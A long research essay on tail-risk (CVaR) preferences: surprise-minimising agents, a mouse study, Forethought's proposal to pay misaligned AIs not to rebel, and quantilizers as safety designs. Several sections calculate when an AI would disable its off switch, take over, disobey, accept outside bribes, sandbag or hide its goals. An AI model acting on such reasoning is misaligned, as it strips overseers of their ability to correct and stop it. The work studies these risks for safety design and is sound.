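CVaR is a special case of Menahem Yaari's dual theory, a form of rank-dependent preferences that distorts the probabilities of outcomes but not the outcomes themselves. According to Peter, Konrad and Skaperdas found in 1993 that greater risk aversion can raise or lower self-protection under the dual theory too. The direction depends on whether the probability of the loss is above or below a threshold. For a small improvement under CVaR, the threshold is $\alpha$.

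A tail-averse agent has much less reason to hold back if it pays for control only when control works, rather than in advance. Liu and colleagues, whose 2009 model Peter also describes, considered payments due only on success, such as a lawyer's contingency fee. In the example, a fee of about 46 paid only if no loss occurs has the same average cost as paying 30 in advance. The fee does not change the worst outcome, so a tail-averse agent has no reason to refuse it.

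Two other results that Peter surveys are reasons not to treat caution as a single trait. Sweeney and Beard proved in 1992 that, for any two expected-utility maximisers, the first spends more on prevention with some technologies and the second spends more with others, so they cannot be ranked by caution across all technologies. Snow found in 2011 that people who distrust their probability estimates invest more in self-protection, but Alary and colleagues gave conditions in 2013 under which this distrust has the opposite effect.

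### Agents rewarded for predictability

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only goal was to avoid surprise. During each episode, the agent fits a probability distribution to the states it has seen so far. It then receives $\log p(s)$ as its reward for each new state $s$, so familiar states bring higher rewards. In a world where nothing happens by itself, such an agent could simply stay still. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose worlds that become disordered unless the agent acts:

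| Task | What disturbs the agent | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | New blocks keep falling | To clear rows |
| Doom | Monsters throw fireballs | To dodge |
| Haunted house | Enemies chase it | To find a room they can't enter |
| Humanoid on a cliff | It slides towards the edge | To brace against the ground |
| Humanoid on a pedestal | Random forces and thrown objects | To keep its balance |

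After 3,000 epochs of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Two baselines that reward novelty, ICM and RND, did worse over time in Tetris and Doom. Berseth and colleagues also compared the agents' state entropy, which measures how spread out the states are, with that of an agent acting at random. The surprise-minimising agent's entropy was lower by 11.9 in Tetris and by 7.3 and 43.1 in two versions of Doom. RND's entropy was within 1.5 of the random agent's in all three.

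The agent removed the source of disorder in Tetris, where it couldn't move away from it. In Doom and the haunted house it could move away, and it avoided the danger. It found the safe room only when given an added reward for exploration, because looking for the doors increased surprise at first.

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, built a world where an agent can either avoid moving particles or stop them. One of two rooms is empty, and the other contains particles that move until the agent tags them, which stops them permanently. The agent sees only a small area around itself. An agent using the method from *SMiRL*, applied to what it could see, often hid in the empty room. Rhinehart and colleagues' agent instead learns a model of the whole world, including the parts it can't currently see, and tries to keep its beliefs about that world concentrated on a few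 states. It looked for the particles and stopped them. An agent rewarded only for gaining information found the particles and watched them.

Rhinehart and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two other worlds. In a Doom arena, their agent turned and shot approaching monsters. In a room with a bouncing box, it froze the box. A variant of the method that also rewards gaining information trapped the box against a wall. The baselines included random actions, a method that rewards influence over future observations, and an "oracle" with privileged information about the world. Each method had three training runs and 150 test episodes in each world. They report that their agent came close to the oracle in several worlds and clearly beat the earlier methods.

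These worlds make control easy. In the two-room world, tagging takes time but always works, so the agent never has to consider the risk of failure. Still, the comparison shows how the scope of the objective matters. Both objectives penalize unpredictability, but the agent intervenes when its objective covers things it can't see and hides when it doesn't. The delivery robot showed the same pattern when its loss expanded from its own accidents to every accident in the warehouse.

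Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that several robots with this objective would probably learn to trap or disable each other, and that a robot among living things might trap or destroy them, unless it expected cooperation to reduce future uncertainty more. Berseth and colleagues had been more hopeful, suggesting that penalising surprise might make up for badly specified rewards by discouraging unusual behaviour that the designer didn't intend.

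*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) later combined surprise minimisation with an ordinary task. It added the surprise reward, with a weight of 0.12, to the reward of an agent that sets energy prices in a simulation. Energy use became steadier than with the standard algorithm alone. The agent can achieve this only by influencing how much energy others use.

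None of these agents minimises CVaR. Entropy doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The delivery robot's slow route has an entropy of zero because its loss is always 4, but a route on which the robot fell off the loading dock every time would also have an entropy of zero. The CVaRs of these routes are 4 and 100. Entropy also doesn't depend on the size of a loss, so a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a 1% chance of losing a million. Rhinehart and colleagues' objective gives the agent a reason to stop even a perfectly predictable movement, which a tail-averse agent would ignore if it did no harm. The experiments show that learning agents can discover how to remove sources of uncertainty when an objective rewards them for it. A tail-averse agent is rewarded for this only where the uncertainty can produce a large loss.

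### Timid mice

A study of mice that does use CVaR found avoidance. Shen, Dayan and Langdon (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled 26 mice that could explore an unfamiliar object in an arena. All of the mice approached cautiously at first, with the tail behind the nose. Seventeen later approached confidently, with the tail exposed, but the other nine, which the study calls timid, never did.

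In the model, a mouse gains information by approaching the object, but believes a predator is more likely to detect it the longer it stays. It updates this belief as it explores, and minimises iterated CVaR. The best fits gave timid mice a smaller $\alpha$, together with a stronger and more rigid expectation of danger. There was no predator, but these mice made only short visits, so they learned little about whether longer ones were safe. An agent that avoids whatever it models as dangerous may never correct its model.

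The fits don't show that the mice are averse to tail risk. Shen and colleagues found that a model with $\alpha = 1$, in which mice differ only in how much danger they expect, fits equally well, though a model in which they differ only in $\alpha$ does not. The dual representation predicts this ambiguity, because an animal that fears bad outcomes can behave like one that believes they are likely. For nine other mice, which explored an object they already knew, the fitted $\alpha$ was larger than even that of the brave mice in the main experiment. If $\alpha$ were a fixed trait, familiarity with the object shouldn't affect it, so the fitted values probably partly reflect what the mice believe.

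The model also excludes intervention. A mouse can approach, stay or retreat, but it can't block the predator's way or remove the object.

### Correcting, doing nothing or leaving

The evidence from these fields agrees on what decides the direction, and small changes to the drone's problem reproduce the pattern. The drone is again 3 units from its path, and the tail-averse agent has $\alpha = 1/2$:

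| Situation | Minimises the mean | Minimises CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Gusts of ±1, corrections always work | Corrects by 1.5 | Corrects by 2 |
| No gusts, corrections fail half the time | Corrects by 1 | Does nothing |
| Gusts of ±1, corrections always work, leaving costs 7 | Corrects by 1.5 | Leaves |

An agent that fears bad outcomes intervenes more when disturbances arrive regardless of its actions and its controls are reliable, as in exponential-cost control and Tetris. When a correction can fail, the worst half of outcomes consists of failures, in which effort only adds to the loss, so the agent has reason to intervene less. A tail-averse agent refuses to pay for prevention when a loss is very likely for the same reason, and a central bank that plans for the worst case does nothing when its policy might backfire.

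When the agent can leave, it compares the loss from leaving with the lowest CVaR it can get by staying. Here those are 7 and 8, so it leaves, although if it had stayed it would have corrected harder than the mean-minimising agent. Similarly, the timid mice kept away from the object, and the surprise-minimising agent hid in the empty room. But leaving helps only if it stops the agent's loss. If the loss still counts how far the drone is from its path, the agent has to stay and correct.

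## Would a tail-averse AI resist shutdown or try to take over?

An AI's overseers can cause it losses by stopping its work. Suppose they interrupt an agent on 2% of its runs, and its loss function counts the unfinished work as a loss of 100. Disabling its off switch would cause a loss of 10. An agent that minimises the mean leaves the switch alone, because interruptions add only 2 to its mean loss. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the CVaR of those interruptions is $0.02 \times 100/0.05 = 40$, so a tail-averse agent disables the switch.

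Now suppose the attempt fails 3% of the time, and failure adds a loss of 200, perhaps because people take the agent out of service. The CVaR of trying is then $10 + 0.03 \times 200/0.05 = 130$, so the tail-averse agent also leaves the switch alone.

| Option | Mean loss | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept interruptions | 2 | 40 |
| Disable the switch, always works | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the switch, fails 3% of the time | 16 | 130 |

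Under the rule that compares the tails of acting and waiting, the tail-averse agent tries to disable the switch only if the chance of failure is below 0.75%. If disabling the switch involved no certain loss, the limit would be 1% for both this agent and the mean-minimising agent. So both agents respond the same way to the danger of getting caught. They respond differently to the certain loss of 10, which is enough to stop the mean-minimising agent but is small compared with the losses in the tail. Overseers therefore can't rely on effort or expense to deter a tail-averse agent. They need a real chance that the attempt will fail, and the agent's model has to include that chance.

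### Paying an AI not to rebel

In a June 2026 report for Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argued that the right kind of risk aversion would make AI systems less likely to rebel. They imagine an AI that ends up with a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. If people give it nothing, it has nothing to lose by rebelling. People could pay it to cooperate and let it spend the money on paperclips, but a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of it. Such a payment would be expensive and would put the AI in a good position to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe the offer.

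Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, ideally with the CARA utility function $u(w) = 1 - e^{-aw}$. This function never exceeds 1, however large $w$ becomes. Suppose $a = 0.01$ per dollar, a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and a successful one brings an arbitrarily large prize. With a 50% chance of success, rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If people promise $x$ dollars for cooperation and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay, cooperating is better when

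$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x > 100 \ln 51 \approx 393.2.$$

An offer of $394 is enough. It would also be enough if the prize were a thousand universes.

More generally, if $q$ is the chance of payment and $s$ the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer has to exceed

$$\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{q}{q-s}.$$

An offer can work only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than success. Once it does, the size of the gap makes surprisingly little difference to the offer needed. With $s$ at 50%, the offer needed falls to $179 if the AI puts the chance of payment at 60%, and rises only to $622 if it puts that chance at 50.1%.

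The $394 is a present value, equivalent to about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future money at 10% a year. Forethought recommends paying tens to thousands of times more, partly in case people have misjudged how risk-averse the AI is or how much it trusts them. An AI with an $a$ 10,000 times smaller would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a good price for the work of a very capable system.

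Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose the AI must choose between the 51% chance of $394 and stealing $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. At $a = 0.01$ it prefers the 51% chance of $394, but it would steal if its risk aversion $a$ were above about 0.07.

The scheme's weak point is that the AI must think payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and a very powerful AI could be almost sure of winning. Even an AI certain of receiving $800 would rebel if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. Forethought accepts this, but expects weaker AIs to come first, or the same AI earlier in training. Such an AI would have to consider that an apparent opportunity to rebel might be a test. People could pay it to reveal its goals and help align its successors.

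### The same offers under CVaR

Forethought doesn't discuss CVaR, so the comparisons with CVaR are ours. We score each option by its average gain in the worst tenth of cases. This is CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ with the sign reversed, because the outcomes are gains rather than losses.

A takeover with a 50% chance of success scores zero, because the worst tenth of cases contains only failures. A payment that arrives with probability 51% also scores zero, whether it is $394 or $394 million. The CVaR agent is therefore indifferent between rebelling and cooperating. If a failed rebellion leaves it worse off than unpaid cooperation would, it cooperates, but not because of the payment. The payment raises the score only if the agent thinks it is more than 90% likely. The agent will still steal $10 from its employer, because failures make up only a tenth of the worst tenth of cases and the theft therefore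 scores $9.

If takeover fails only 5% of the time, half of the worst tenth of cases are successes. For a prize $W$ the score is $W/2$, which grows without limit as the prize grows. A CARA agent with $a = 0.01$ would give up the same takeover for about $300 paid for sure, whatever the prize. The table gives the sure payment that each kind of agent would accept instead of trying to win a very large $W$:

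| Chance that takeover fails | CARA, a = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69 | Any amount | 0.5 W |
| 10% | $230 | Any amount | 0.9 W |
| 5% | $300 | 0.5 W | 0.95 W |
| 1% | $461 | 0.9 W | 0.99 W |

When a takeover is unlikely to succeed, the CVaR agent would accept an even smaller payment than the CARA agent to not attempt one, provided it trusts that it will receive the payment. But once the chance of failure drops below $\alpha$, the payment it requires rises from almost nothing to a share of the universe. This is because CVaR is positively homogeneous, so it ranks gambles over galaxies the same way it ranks those gambles over pennies.

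Punishing failure doesn't help much. If the agent loses $M$ when it fails, and fails 5% of the time, takeover scores $(W-M)/2$, so the punishment has to be as large as the prize $W$ to remove the incentive. Setting $\alpha = 0.01$ would make this takeover worthless to the agent again, but a payment would also be worthless unless the agent were more than 99% sure of receiving it.

The same difference appears when outsiders try to hire the AI. Forethought argues that a CARA agent would take a 51% chance of $394 from its developers over a 50% chance of the whole universe from anyone else, so credibility matters more than the size of the offer. A CVaR agent at $\alpha = 0.1$ only needs the chance of payment to exceed 90%. Above that threshold, size matters too, so a large enough bribe that it is 95% sure of receiving beats any modest wage from its developers.

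### Taking over to prevent a catastrophe

An AI that is averse to terrible outcomes might seek control of the world to prevent them. Forethought takes this worry seriously because an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is intensely averse to large losses. In its example, the AI wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and each dollar can make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. This AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

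The next case adds a 20% chance of a catastrophe that produces 2,000 red paperclips. A successful rebellion would prevent it. If the AI cooperates and people pay it, it can make 394 blue paperclips to offset part of the damage. As before, rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and cooperation has a 51% chance of being paid.

| Outcome | Rebel | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, nothing to offset it | 10% | 9.8% |
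| Catastrophe, offset by 394 blue paperclips | 0 | 10.2% |

The CARA agent cooperates even though doing so doubles the chance of catastrophe. The 394 blue paperclips remove about 98% of the utility loss, so cooperating is equivalent to about a 9.998% chance of the full catastrophe, compared with 10% for rebelling. The difference is small because $394 is close to the minimum offer, and a larger payment would increase it.

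The example assumes that the AI can always use its payment to offset the catastrophe. It couldn't if the catastrophe also destroyed the blue paperclips or came before the AI could make any. If the AI has a 51% chance of being paid, the offset has to work at least 98% of the time, or the AI rebels however much people offer. If the chance is 99%, the offset has to work only about half the time. So the argument is fragile in the published example but fairly robust for an AI that trusts its employers to pay.

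The argument for cooperation fails for CVaR. For a CVaR agent, 394 blue paperclips only reduce a loss of 2,000 to 1,606. At $\alpha = 0.2$, rebelling has a CVaR of 1,000 and cooperating 1,799, so the agent rebels. Below $\alpha = 0.098$, both options have a CVaR of 2,000 because the tail contains only full catastrophes. The agent prefers cooperation only when $\alpha$ is between 0.098 and about 0.1005.

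Greater trust in payment doesn't make the CVaR agent cooperate either. Suppose payment is 99% likely and takeover is 95% likely to succeed. The CARA agent cooperates, but a CVaR agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ rebels because doing so lowers its CVaR from about 1,614 to 200, even if success brings no prize beyond preventing the catastrophe. Forethought's reassuring result therefore depends on exponential utility.

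### Disobeying to avoid a catastrophe

An AI can also reduce the chance of catastrophe by refusing instructions. Forethought gives the example of a CARA agent that cares only about human welfare. If people asked it to do something that would almost certainly help a great deal but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future, it might refuse. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates.

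Payment for obedience helps here too. Suppose obeying raises the chance of catastrophe from $r$ to $r'$, and in a fraction $q$ of catastrophes the AI has received a payment that it can use to offset the damage. If the payment is large enough, the CARA agent cares almost only about the catastrophes that it can't offset, so it obeys when

$$r'(1-q) < r.$$

With $q$ at 50%, the AI tolerates a doubling of the risk, and at 90% a tenfold increase. If the original risk was tiny, an instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and $q$ would have to exceed 99.9% for the AI to tolerate that. Forethought doesn't regard this as a full solution. It advises companies not to combine CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation, and prefers goals such as following instructions within limits, where gross disobedience is itself the catastrophe to avoid.

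CVaR behaves differently, and whether it does better depends on how likely the agent thinks the payment is. Suppose a catastrophe has a loss of 2,000, the payment is 394 and $\alpha = 0.05$. If payment is 90% likely, the agent obeys only when doing so raises the risk by less than about 22% relative to its current level. A certain payment always lowers CVaR by 394, so the agent will accept an increase in risk of nearly one percentage point. It would let a one-in-a-million risk grow almost 10,000-fold, whereas a CARA agent with the same certain payment would stop at about 51-fold. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the people giving the instructions have judged the risk correctly.

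### Taking over to escape unpredictable people

An AI might also take over to escape the uncertainty that human decisions create, but this hardly changes the payment that a CARA agent needs. In Forethought's calculation, success is worth 1,000 paperclips, and independent random noise $Y$ affects every outcome except success. Write $M = E[e^{-aY}]$ for the effect of the noise. The AI cooperates when

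$$e^{-ax} < \frac{0.01}{0.51} + \frac{0.5\,e^{-1000a}}{0.51\,M}.$$

Without noise, $M$ is 1, and the AI needs enough money to make 392.95 paperclips. As the noise grows without limit, the last term vanishes and the requirement rises to 393.18. Noise makes a failed rebellion and cooperation, paid or unpaid, worse by the same factor. Rebellion gains an advantage only through its noise-free outcome, which was already so close to the upper bound on utility that the advantage is negligible.

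Under CVaR, noise can determine whether the AI cooperates. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, takeover fails 7% of the time, and payment for cooperating is certain. Without noise, takeover scores 300 paperclips, because three tenths of its tail consists of successes worth 1,000 each, so an offer of 394 is more than enough to secure cooperation. If we add normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 100, cooperation's score falls by 175.5, because its worst tenth now consists of bad draws. Takeover still scores 300, because its tail includes all of its failures, not just the unlucky ones, so the noise among them averages out. The offer must now be at least 475.5, and the required increase grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. In the same situation, the payment a CARA agent needs rises only from 265.87 to 265.89, and no amount of noise would raise it above 265.93.

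### Why Forethought prefers expected utility

Forethought considers and rejects rank-dependent preferences, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among all possible outcomes. CVaR belongs to this family.

The main objection is that such preferences violate independence, one of the four axioms of expected utility. If an agent prefers option A to option B, independence requires it to prefer a lottery between A and a fixed outcome C to a lottery between B and C with the same probabilities. Under CVaR, adding C can change which outcomes of A and B fall in the tail, and so reverse the preference. This is why the agent in Gagne and Dayan's example would pay first to remove the option to stop and later to get it back. Philosophers call a series of trades that exploits such a reversal a money pump. Forethought worries that a sophisticated AI would notice this kind of defect and reason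 its way out of risk aversion. CARA agents maximise expected utility, so they are immune to the usual money pumps. A CVaR agent can avoid such reversals by keeping the threshold it chose at the start, as the loss-tracking method does.

Another advantage that Forethought claims for CARA is that independent risks elsewhere don't affect the agent's choices. CVaR lacks this property. Consider a gamble that gains 10 with probability 95% and loses 100 otherwise. On its own, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is a loss of 45, so the agent refuses it. Now suppose the agent also faces an unrelated 10% chance of losing 10,000, say because people might shut it down. The worst 10% of outcomes are now exactly the shutdowns, and the gamble's mean across them is a gain of 4.5. The agent accepts the gamble because the shutdown risk has made it risk-neutral about smaller, independent risks.

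To judge whether a CVaR agent has chosen correctly between two gambles, a trainer would have to know what other risks the agent thinks it faces, but with a CARA agent the trainer can ignore those risks.

Repetition has a similar effect. A CVaR agent that refuses the gamble once will accept a package of 200 independent repetitions, because their combined CVaR is below zero. If many copies of one AI each face a similar gamble, they might likewise all prefer that every copy take it. Forethought points out that a CARA agent that dislikes each independent gamble on its own also dislikes the whole set, so neither repetition nor copying gives it a reason to take more risk.

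### Objections and replies

One objection from online readers of the report was that risk aversion might only delay a takeover. A commenter on the EA Forum, where Forethought announced the report, suggested that cautious AIs might do nothing, or accept deals, until a takeover was nearly certain to work. Risk-neutral AIs might make early attempts that were likely to fail, and people would learn from them. A reader of the Forethought newsletter also worried about losing these "warning shots".

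MacAskill replied that an AI that revealed its misalignment for money would give a similar warning without the damage. Thornley added that risk-neutral AIs would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of success, so waiting for an attempt would itself be risky. He also noted that companies could explain away a failed attempt as a malfunction. The commenter still thought people would take an actual attempt far more seriously than a confession bought in a laboratory. Companies might also respond to confessions by retraining models until they stopped accepting deals. This seems a serious problem, because the retraining could select for AIs that hide their goals better.

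CVaR makes the problem of delay worse. A CARA agent's price rises gradually as takeover becomes more likely to succeed, and is still only $461 at a 99% chance of success. A CVaR agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ seems harmless until its chance of success passes 90%, and then its price becomes a share of the prize.

Another commenter argued that a risk-averse AI is an optimiser that wants to prevent some outcome. It would put all its effort into doing so, with the usual dangers of a misaligned goal, and would want to control, among other things, the people who might interfere. Thornley answered with the two calculations about catastrophes and noise. He agreed that they don't cover extremely powerful AIs, for which a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay what they promised. For CARA agents below that level of power, his reply works as long as payments can offset catastrophes. For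 CVaR agents, both calculations fail and the objection is largely right.

A related objection is that developers could cut off an AI's income or shut it down at any time, by accident or on purpose, and this danger adds up over the years. An escape attempt is dangerous only once, so escape might eventually look like the safer choice. Thornley replied that a CARA agent is in effect short-sighted, because it cares mostly about its next $400 or so. At a wage of $10 a day, it will probably earn that before anything goes wrong, while an escape attempt would put that money at risk immediately.

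The off-switch example shows that long horizons encourage resistance to oversight, with or without tail aversion, if an agent adds up its losses over many runs. Suppose each interruption has a loss of 100, and one successful attempt to disable the switch would end interruptions permanently. Over a single run, the tail-averse agent leaves the switch alone, because the CVaR is 40 for interruption and 130 for the attempt. Over ten runs, the CVaR of the interruptions rises to 134, and the agent makes the attempt. An agent that minimises mean loss does so at nine runs, when the mean loss is 18 from interruptions and 16 from the attempt.

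Readers also doubted that such AIs would be useful. Alignment research and running a large company both involve taking risks with resources. And if an AI works only for pay, its work may be only as good as people can measure. Forethought replies that the AI would be risk-averse about its own resources, and that its employer could design its pay to encourage it to take risks with other people's, as hedge funds already do with their traders.

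Payment could also discourage an AI from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose that doing a task properly would lower the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, whereas an AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would want $1.99.

For work that people can't yet judge, Forethought suggests paying later. If the AI thinks it has a 51% chance of being paid in five years, and good work would end its chances of takeover, the offer has to be about $633. One commenter pointed out that if people pay only for advice they accept, an AI will tell them what they want to hear. Thornley proposed paying a basic wage for following instructions, whatever people think of the advice, and a bonus later if they can tell that the advice was good. The bonus motivates a CARA agent even when it is far from certain, but it would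 often fail to motivate a CVaR agent, which at $\alpha = 0.1$ would ignore any bonus it thought less than 90% likely.

### Evidence from language models

The $394 offer and the comparisons with CVaR follow from assumed preferences and probabilities. Researchers have also measured how real language models respond to risk, mostly by asking them to choose between gambles.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. Ordinary safety training therefore seems to make models somewhat more cautious about money, even when no one intends it to.

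Some models are also more risk-averse when the stakes are higher. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's expected value that a model gives up to avoid the risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% for gambles worth $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but its premium reached about 8% as the stakes rose. Two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

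A CVaR agent with a fixed $\alpha$ would have the same percentage premium at every scale, whereas the frontier models' premium rises with the stakes. CARA predicts a rise, but a far steeper one. With $a = 0.01$, an agent would value a coin flip for $20 million at no more than $69. Even at these stakes, the frontier models are much closer to risk neutrality than to the agent that would accept $394 instead of a chance at the universe. The paper also warns that a test with small sums can mislead someone who later entrusts the model with large ones.

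Few of these measurements concern power or survival. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models towards CARA and then gave them questionnaires. The models' answers about seeking power changed modestly, and their answers about survival shifted in different directions across models. The largest consistent side effect was a stronger preference for immediate reward. Dhoot and colleagues caution that an increase in power-seeking from such training could outweigh the benefit of easier deals. Questionnaire answers may also poorly predict what a model does when someone tries to stop it.

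*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to CVaR by testing models fine-tuned for a chosen tail fraction. Its experiments measure performance and how well the models adapt to risk levels absent from training. A test of the off-switch example would give such a model a working way to block an interruption, tell it how often the attempt fails, and vary that rate. With the numbers used above, a model that minimised CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ would stop trying to block the interruption once the failure rate passed 0.75%, and a model that minimised the mean would never try.

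## How could tail risk serve as a safety criterion without rewarding control?

The incentive to disable the off switch arises because the agent must minimize its tail risk. A designer could instead set a limit on tail risk, or use it only to choose between plans that already do the job. We can test such designs on the off-switch example, where accepting interruptions (a loss of 100 on 2% of runs) has a CVaR of 40 at $\alpha = 0.05$, while reliably disabling the switch gives a loss of 10 on every run and so has a CVaR of 10. All calculations with these numbers are ours.

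### Meeting a target in expectation

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents that try to bring an expected total into a given range, called an aspiration, instead of maximizing or minimizing it.

Suppose an agent has to make a factory's expected output 15 widgets. It works backwards through its model to find the lowest and highest expected output it could still reach after each action. It then picks a candidate action freely. If 15 lies in the range for that action, the agent takes it. If the range is 18 to 25, the closest it can get is 18, so the agent also picks a counteracting action, say one with a range of 5 to 12. It tosses a coin between the two and aims for 18 or 12, which averages 15. After each step it sets a new target for the state it has reached, so that the targets still average out correctly.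 If the model is right, expected output is exactly 15. The full method handles several quantities at once, as when an agent must buy ten pieces of fruit for at most a euro each.

In the LessWrong argument about variance, the factory AI gained from taking over its suppliers because every random fluctuation lowered its score. An agent that targets an expected output of 15 widgets doesn't have this reason to take over, because fluctuations that average out don't affect its expected output. But a policy that produces 0 or 30 widgets with equal probability also meets the target, so a designer would still want to discourage variation in output.

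Variance can enter when the agent picks its candidate actions. A quick method is to prefer actions whose range already contains the target, because they need no coin toss. A more thorough one computes the variance of the total. If the next step adds $\delta$ and the expected total after it is $V(s')$, the second moment $M$ (the expected square of the total) satisfies

$$M(s,a) = E\big[\delta^2 + 2\delta V(s') + M(s')\big], \qquad \text{Var}(s,a) = M(s,a) - Q(s,a)^2,$$

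where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total after action $a$. The agent can compute this backwards from the last step, provided it knows how it will choose its later actions.

### Why the criteria stay soft

An agent that picked the plan with the lowest variance among all those that meet the target would again have a reason to take over the suppliers. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any of their safety criteria, because optimisation can itself have unintended consequences, and the same reasoning applies to variance. They suggest adding up the criteria $g_j$ with weights $c_j$ and choosing each action with probability proportional to

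$$\exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j c_j\, g_j(a)\Big).$$

Bad scores make an action less likely to be chosen, but the best score doesn't guarantee that it will be. They argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

The protection this gives depends on $\beta$. Suppose 1,000 plans meet the target. One of them locks people out of the factory and has a penalty of 0, while the others have a penalty of 1. A strict minimiser always locks people out. The agent does so 0.3% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 10$. Randomness also helps little if many of the adequate plans are harmful.

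Two of their other criteria concern power and unusual behaviour. The first, disordering potential, is the entropy of the least predictable future the agent could bring about from a given state, whether deliberately or by malfunctioning. An agent with four choices at each of ten steps, each leading with certainty to a different state, has a disordering potential of $10 \ln 4 \approx 13.9$. If people will stop it after two steps, the potential is only 2.8, so this criterion counts against disabling the off switch.

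However, the formula also includes randomness that the agent doesn't cause. Someone who moves at random between four places adds $\ln 4$ at every step, so shutting that person out would also lower the potential by 13.9 over ten steps. This is a further reason not to minimise the criterion strictly.

The other criterion is the KL divergence of the agent's behaviour from a default policy, which the agent might learn by watching people do similar tasks. The divergence adds up over time, so a long plan made of mildly unusual steps gets a large penalty. If the agent takes five steps in a row, each of which people would take 10% of the time, the total is $5 \ln 10 \approx 11.5$.

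### Tail risk as a limit

An aspiration can also specify probabilities, for example at least a 95% chance of finishing a delivery and at most a 1% chance of a fall. Once the chance of a fall is below 1%, the agent gains nothing by reducing it further.

CVaR can be limited in the same way, although Dima and colleagues don't discuss this. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the expected total cost with any fixed reserve $w$ is at least CVaR. An agent that tracks its running loss can therefore keep CVaR below a limit by keeping that expected cost below the same limit.

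In the off-switch example, accepting interruptions gives a CVaR of 40, so a limit of 50 removes the agent's reason to disable the switch, while a limit of 30 forces it to disable the switch or declare the task impossible. The designer therefore has to set the limit above the tail risk that oversight creates. Over ten runs, that risk is 134, so a limit set for a single run would be far too strict.

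### Capping the agent's own choices

A limit doesn't determine how the agent should stay within it. An agent that accepts any good enough plan might build a second agent that maximises. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design that could avoid this. It starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from that at random. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no action then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution.

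CVaR's adversary works under the same cap, but it moves probability to the worst outcomes, while a quantilizer moves it to the highest-scoring actions. The quantilizer's cap limits the harm from anything its score leaves out. If action $a$ has an unmeasured cost $c(a) \ge 0$, then

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}E_{\text{base}}[c].$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

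Suppose people doing the agent's job sabotage the off switch on one run in 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour does so on at most one run in 10,000, however much its score rewards sabotage. This limit holds even if the loss function omits the harm of sabotage. An agent that minimises CVaR has no such protection, because its adversary can't change the losses.

| | CVaR | Quantilizer |
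|---|---|---|
| What the cap limits | How far the adversary can change the probability of each trajectory | How far the agent can change the probability of each action |
| Reference distribution | The nominal model | Trusted behaviour |
| What it bounds | Expected loss if the model's probabilities are wrong | Expected harm that the score omits |
| What it leaves open | Losses left out, events with probability zero | Harm from ordinary actions, long sequences of choices |

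The quantilizer's bound requires that the unmeasured effects aren't large benefits. Suppose half of people's usual actions have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half have an unmeasured harm of 100, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores better, a 0.5-quantilizer causes a harm of 100 on every run. Carey proves that when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

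Carey also tested quantilizers on three games whose scores differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 recorded human runs per game and did better than the score maximisers in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, with $q = 0.01$, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied to only one of the three games, a pinball game where imitation did better.

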